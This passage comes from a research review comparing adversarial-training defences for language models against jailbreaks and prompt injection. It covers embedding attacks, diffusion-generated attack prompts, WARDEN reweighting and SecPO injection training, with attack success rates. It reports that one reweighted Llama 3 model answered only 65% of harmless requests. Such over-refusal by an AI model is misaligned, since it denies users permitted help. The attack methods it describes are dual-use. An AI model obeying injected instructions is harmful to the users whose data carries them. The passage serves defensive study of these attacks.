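| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
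| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

The diffusion prompts are ordinary text, and they broke every earlier defence on at least three quarters of behaviours. For these models, Hu and colleagues had set CAT's radius to ten million, which is effectively unlimited. The training attacker could in principle have reached any prompt of the same length, but it took only 20 gradient steps from a known request and stopped at a nearby failure, so the larger radius didn't make it search the whole ball.

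The last two rows show what the embedding attacks add. Training on the diffusion prompts alone protected the model well against similar prompts, but scrambled requests still succeeded 88% of the time. Adding embedding attacks reduced that to zero, so the two kinds of training covered different weaknesses. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, at least one attack broke 93% of behaviours for CAT, 75% for MixAT and 18% for DAT.

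Most of DAT's advantage is against the diffusion attack, which resembles its own training prompts. No other single attack broke more than 8% of behaviours for DAT, 4% for MixAT or 13% for CAT. The table also has no test on translated or past-tense requests, the failures that motivated the work. Better evidence for the diagnosis is that raising the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the diffusion attack's success from 54% to 22%. Prompt quality also mattered. At equal helpfulness, training on the 16 best prompts per behaviour stopped 78% of these attacks, while training on the 16 worst stopped 39%.

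Hu and colleagues also prove that training on generated prompts approximates training on natural ones, with an error of at most $2Mt$. Here $M$ caps the absolute value of the loss, and $t$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the generated prompts differ from natural ones. When $t$ is 1 the bound is trivial, because two losses between $-M$ and $M$ can't differ by more than $2M$. Hu and colleagues don't measure $t$, and keeping only the best 16 prompts in 1,000 changes the distribution the proof covers.

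### Giving hard examples more weight

Zhang and colleagues propose a smaller change, called WARDEN, which leaves the attacks alone and changes how training combines their losses. CAT averages the loss over all its examples, so a few requests that remain easy to exploit have little influence. WARDEN asks for the worst average over all reweightings of the examples that stay within a fixed distance $r$ of equal weights. It measures distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory. The problem reduces to minimising

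$$\lambda r+(\lambda+\kappa)\,\log\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{L}{\lambda+\kappa}\Big)\Big]$$

where $L$ is an example's adversarial loss, κ is a small constant for stability, and training adjusts λ as it goes. Each example gets a weight proportional to $\exp(L/(λ+κ))$. If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 4, and λ+κ is 1, the hard one gets 87% of the weight. If λ+κ is 10, it gets 31%, close to an equal share.

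Reweighting reduced attack success most where the original method's rate was highest. For CAPO, it cut the average attack success rate from 22.6% to 12.1% on Zephyr and from 44.1% to 20.6% on Mistral. For CAT on Mistral, the rate fell from 10.0% to about 5.7%. Adding WARDEN to MixAT on Zephyr lowered the rate from 1.25% to zero, but Zhang and colleagues used only 40 harmful requests, so the difference amounts to roughly two successful attacks. Reweighting sometimes led to over-refusal. One version of Llama 3 resisted every attack but answered only 65% of simple harmless requests.

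WARDEN can't close the gap that Hu and colleagues describe because it can only shift weight among requests already in the training data. A past-tense request missing from that data gets no weight at any value of λ.

### A negative result on prompt injection

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material a model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email or a web page. One training example in *SecPO* asks for a program that finds prime numbers, but the accompanying data contains an instruction to produce an anagram of "fire". The model should write the program and ignore the anagram.

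Chen and colleagues wanted to train on strong injections and tried embeddings first, because text searches are slow. They put ten extra vectors into each injection, starting from the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and". They then adjusted the vectors for five or ten steps to make the model follow the injection, and trained the model to prefer the answer that ignored it. The two step counts and three positions for the vectors gave six configurations.

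All six had higher attack success rates, from 2.2% to 7.0%, than the existing method, which trains on injections from a fixed text template and had a rate of 1.8%. Ten steps always gave lower rates than five, but could seriously damage the model's general abilities. With the vectors placed between sentences, going from five steps to ten lowered attack success from 3.3% to 2.2%, but also lowered the score on a hard knowledge test from 45.2% to 25.9% and on school mathematics from 83.0% to 69.7%.

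Chen and colleagues therefore trained on text. Under a genetic attack that could try 800 injections per example, the success rate against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 89.1% after training on fixed text and 29.2% after training on text found by search. It fell to 12.3% when they also changed the loss. The older loss, direct preference optimisation, keeps the model close to the original model's insecure behaviour on the injected input, while the new loss keeps it close to the original's behaviour on the same input without the injection. CAPO similarly compares the attacked model with the original on the unaltered request.

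The negative result has limited scope because the 1.8% and the 2.2% to 7.0% come from a test with six fixed attack templates. The genetic attack succeeded 89.1% of the time against the model that scored 1.8%, so a low score on this test is weak evidence of robustness to stronger attacks. The embedding trials also used the older loss, and the paper doesn't report combining embedding attacks with the new one.

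### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what the attacker could change during training, in the alternative they compared against and in how they counted successes.

| Study | Embedding attack in training | Compared with | How the test counts success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and Wang | Every token of the request, up to 0.05 | Untrained model | Average over five tries |
| Hu and colleagues | Every token, no distance limit, 20 or 40 steps | Untrained model and other defences | Any success, in up to 1,000 tries or more |
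| Chen and colleagues | Ten added vectors, 5 or 10 small steps | Training on fixed text injections | Any success among six templates |

How successful attacks are counted can by itself make the same method look strong or weak. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the expected average over five attempts is 0.1%, but the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 63%. CAT's results, an average of 2.1% on Llama 3 in one study and 88% in another, therefore do not directly conflict, though the attacks and training settings also differed.

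Resisting jailbreaks also takes different skills from resisting injections. A model should refuse a harmful request however it is worded, so it can learn one response for every altered version. An injected instruction may be harmless in itself, but the model has to ignore it because of its source while still doing the user's task. Training on perturbations that make the model more likely to obey may teach it little about telling data from instructions. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

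The injection trials may also have used attacks that were too weak. Their step size was 0.0005, compared with 0.1 in Hu and colleagues' training, although the two may scale their steps differently. Windows malware detectors similarly gained nothing from feature-space examples that had barely moved. But the injection training damaged the model's general ability, so it was not too gentle to have any effect. Its loss also had no separate term for ordinary requests, whereas CAT's does.

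The compute advantage of embeddings has also narrowed, because a defender can reuse text attacks. Chen and colleagues saved the injections found against the 8-billion-parameter Llama and trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on them, without searching for more, in seven hours on eight GPUs. With the new loss, the genetic attack succeeded against the Qwen model 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% after training on fixed text.
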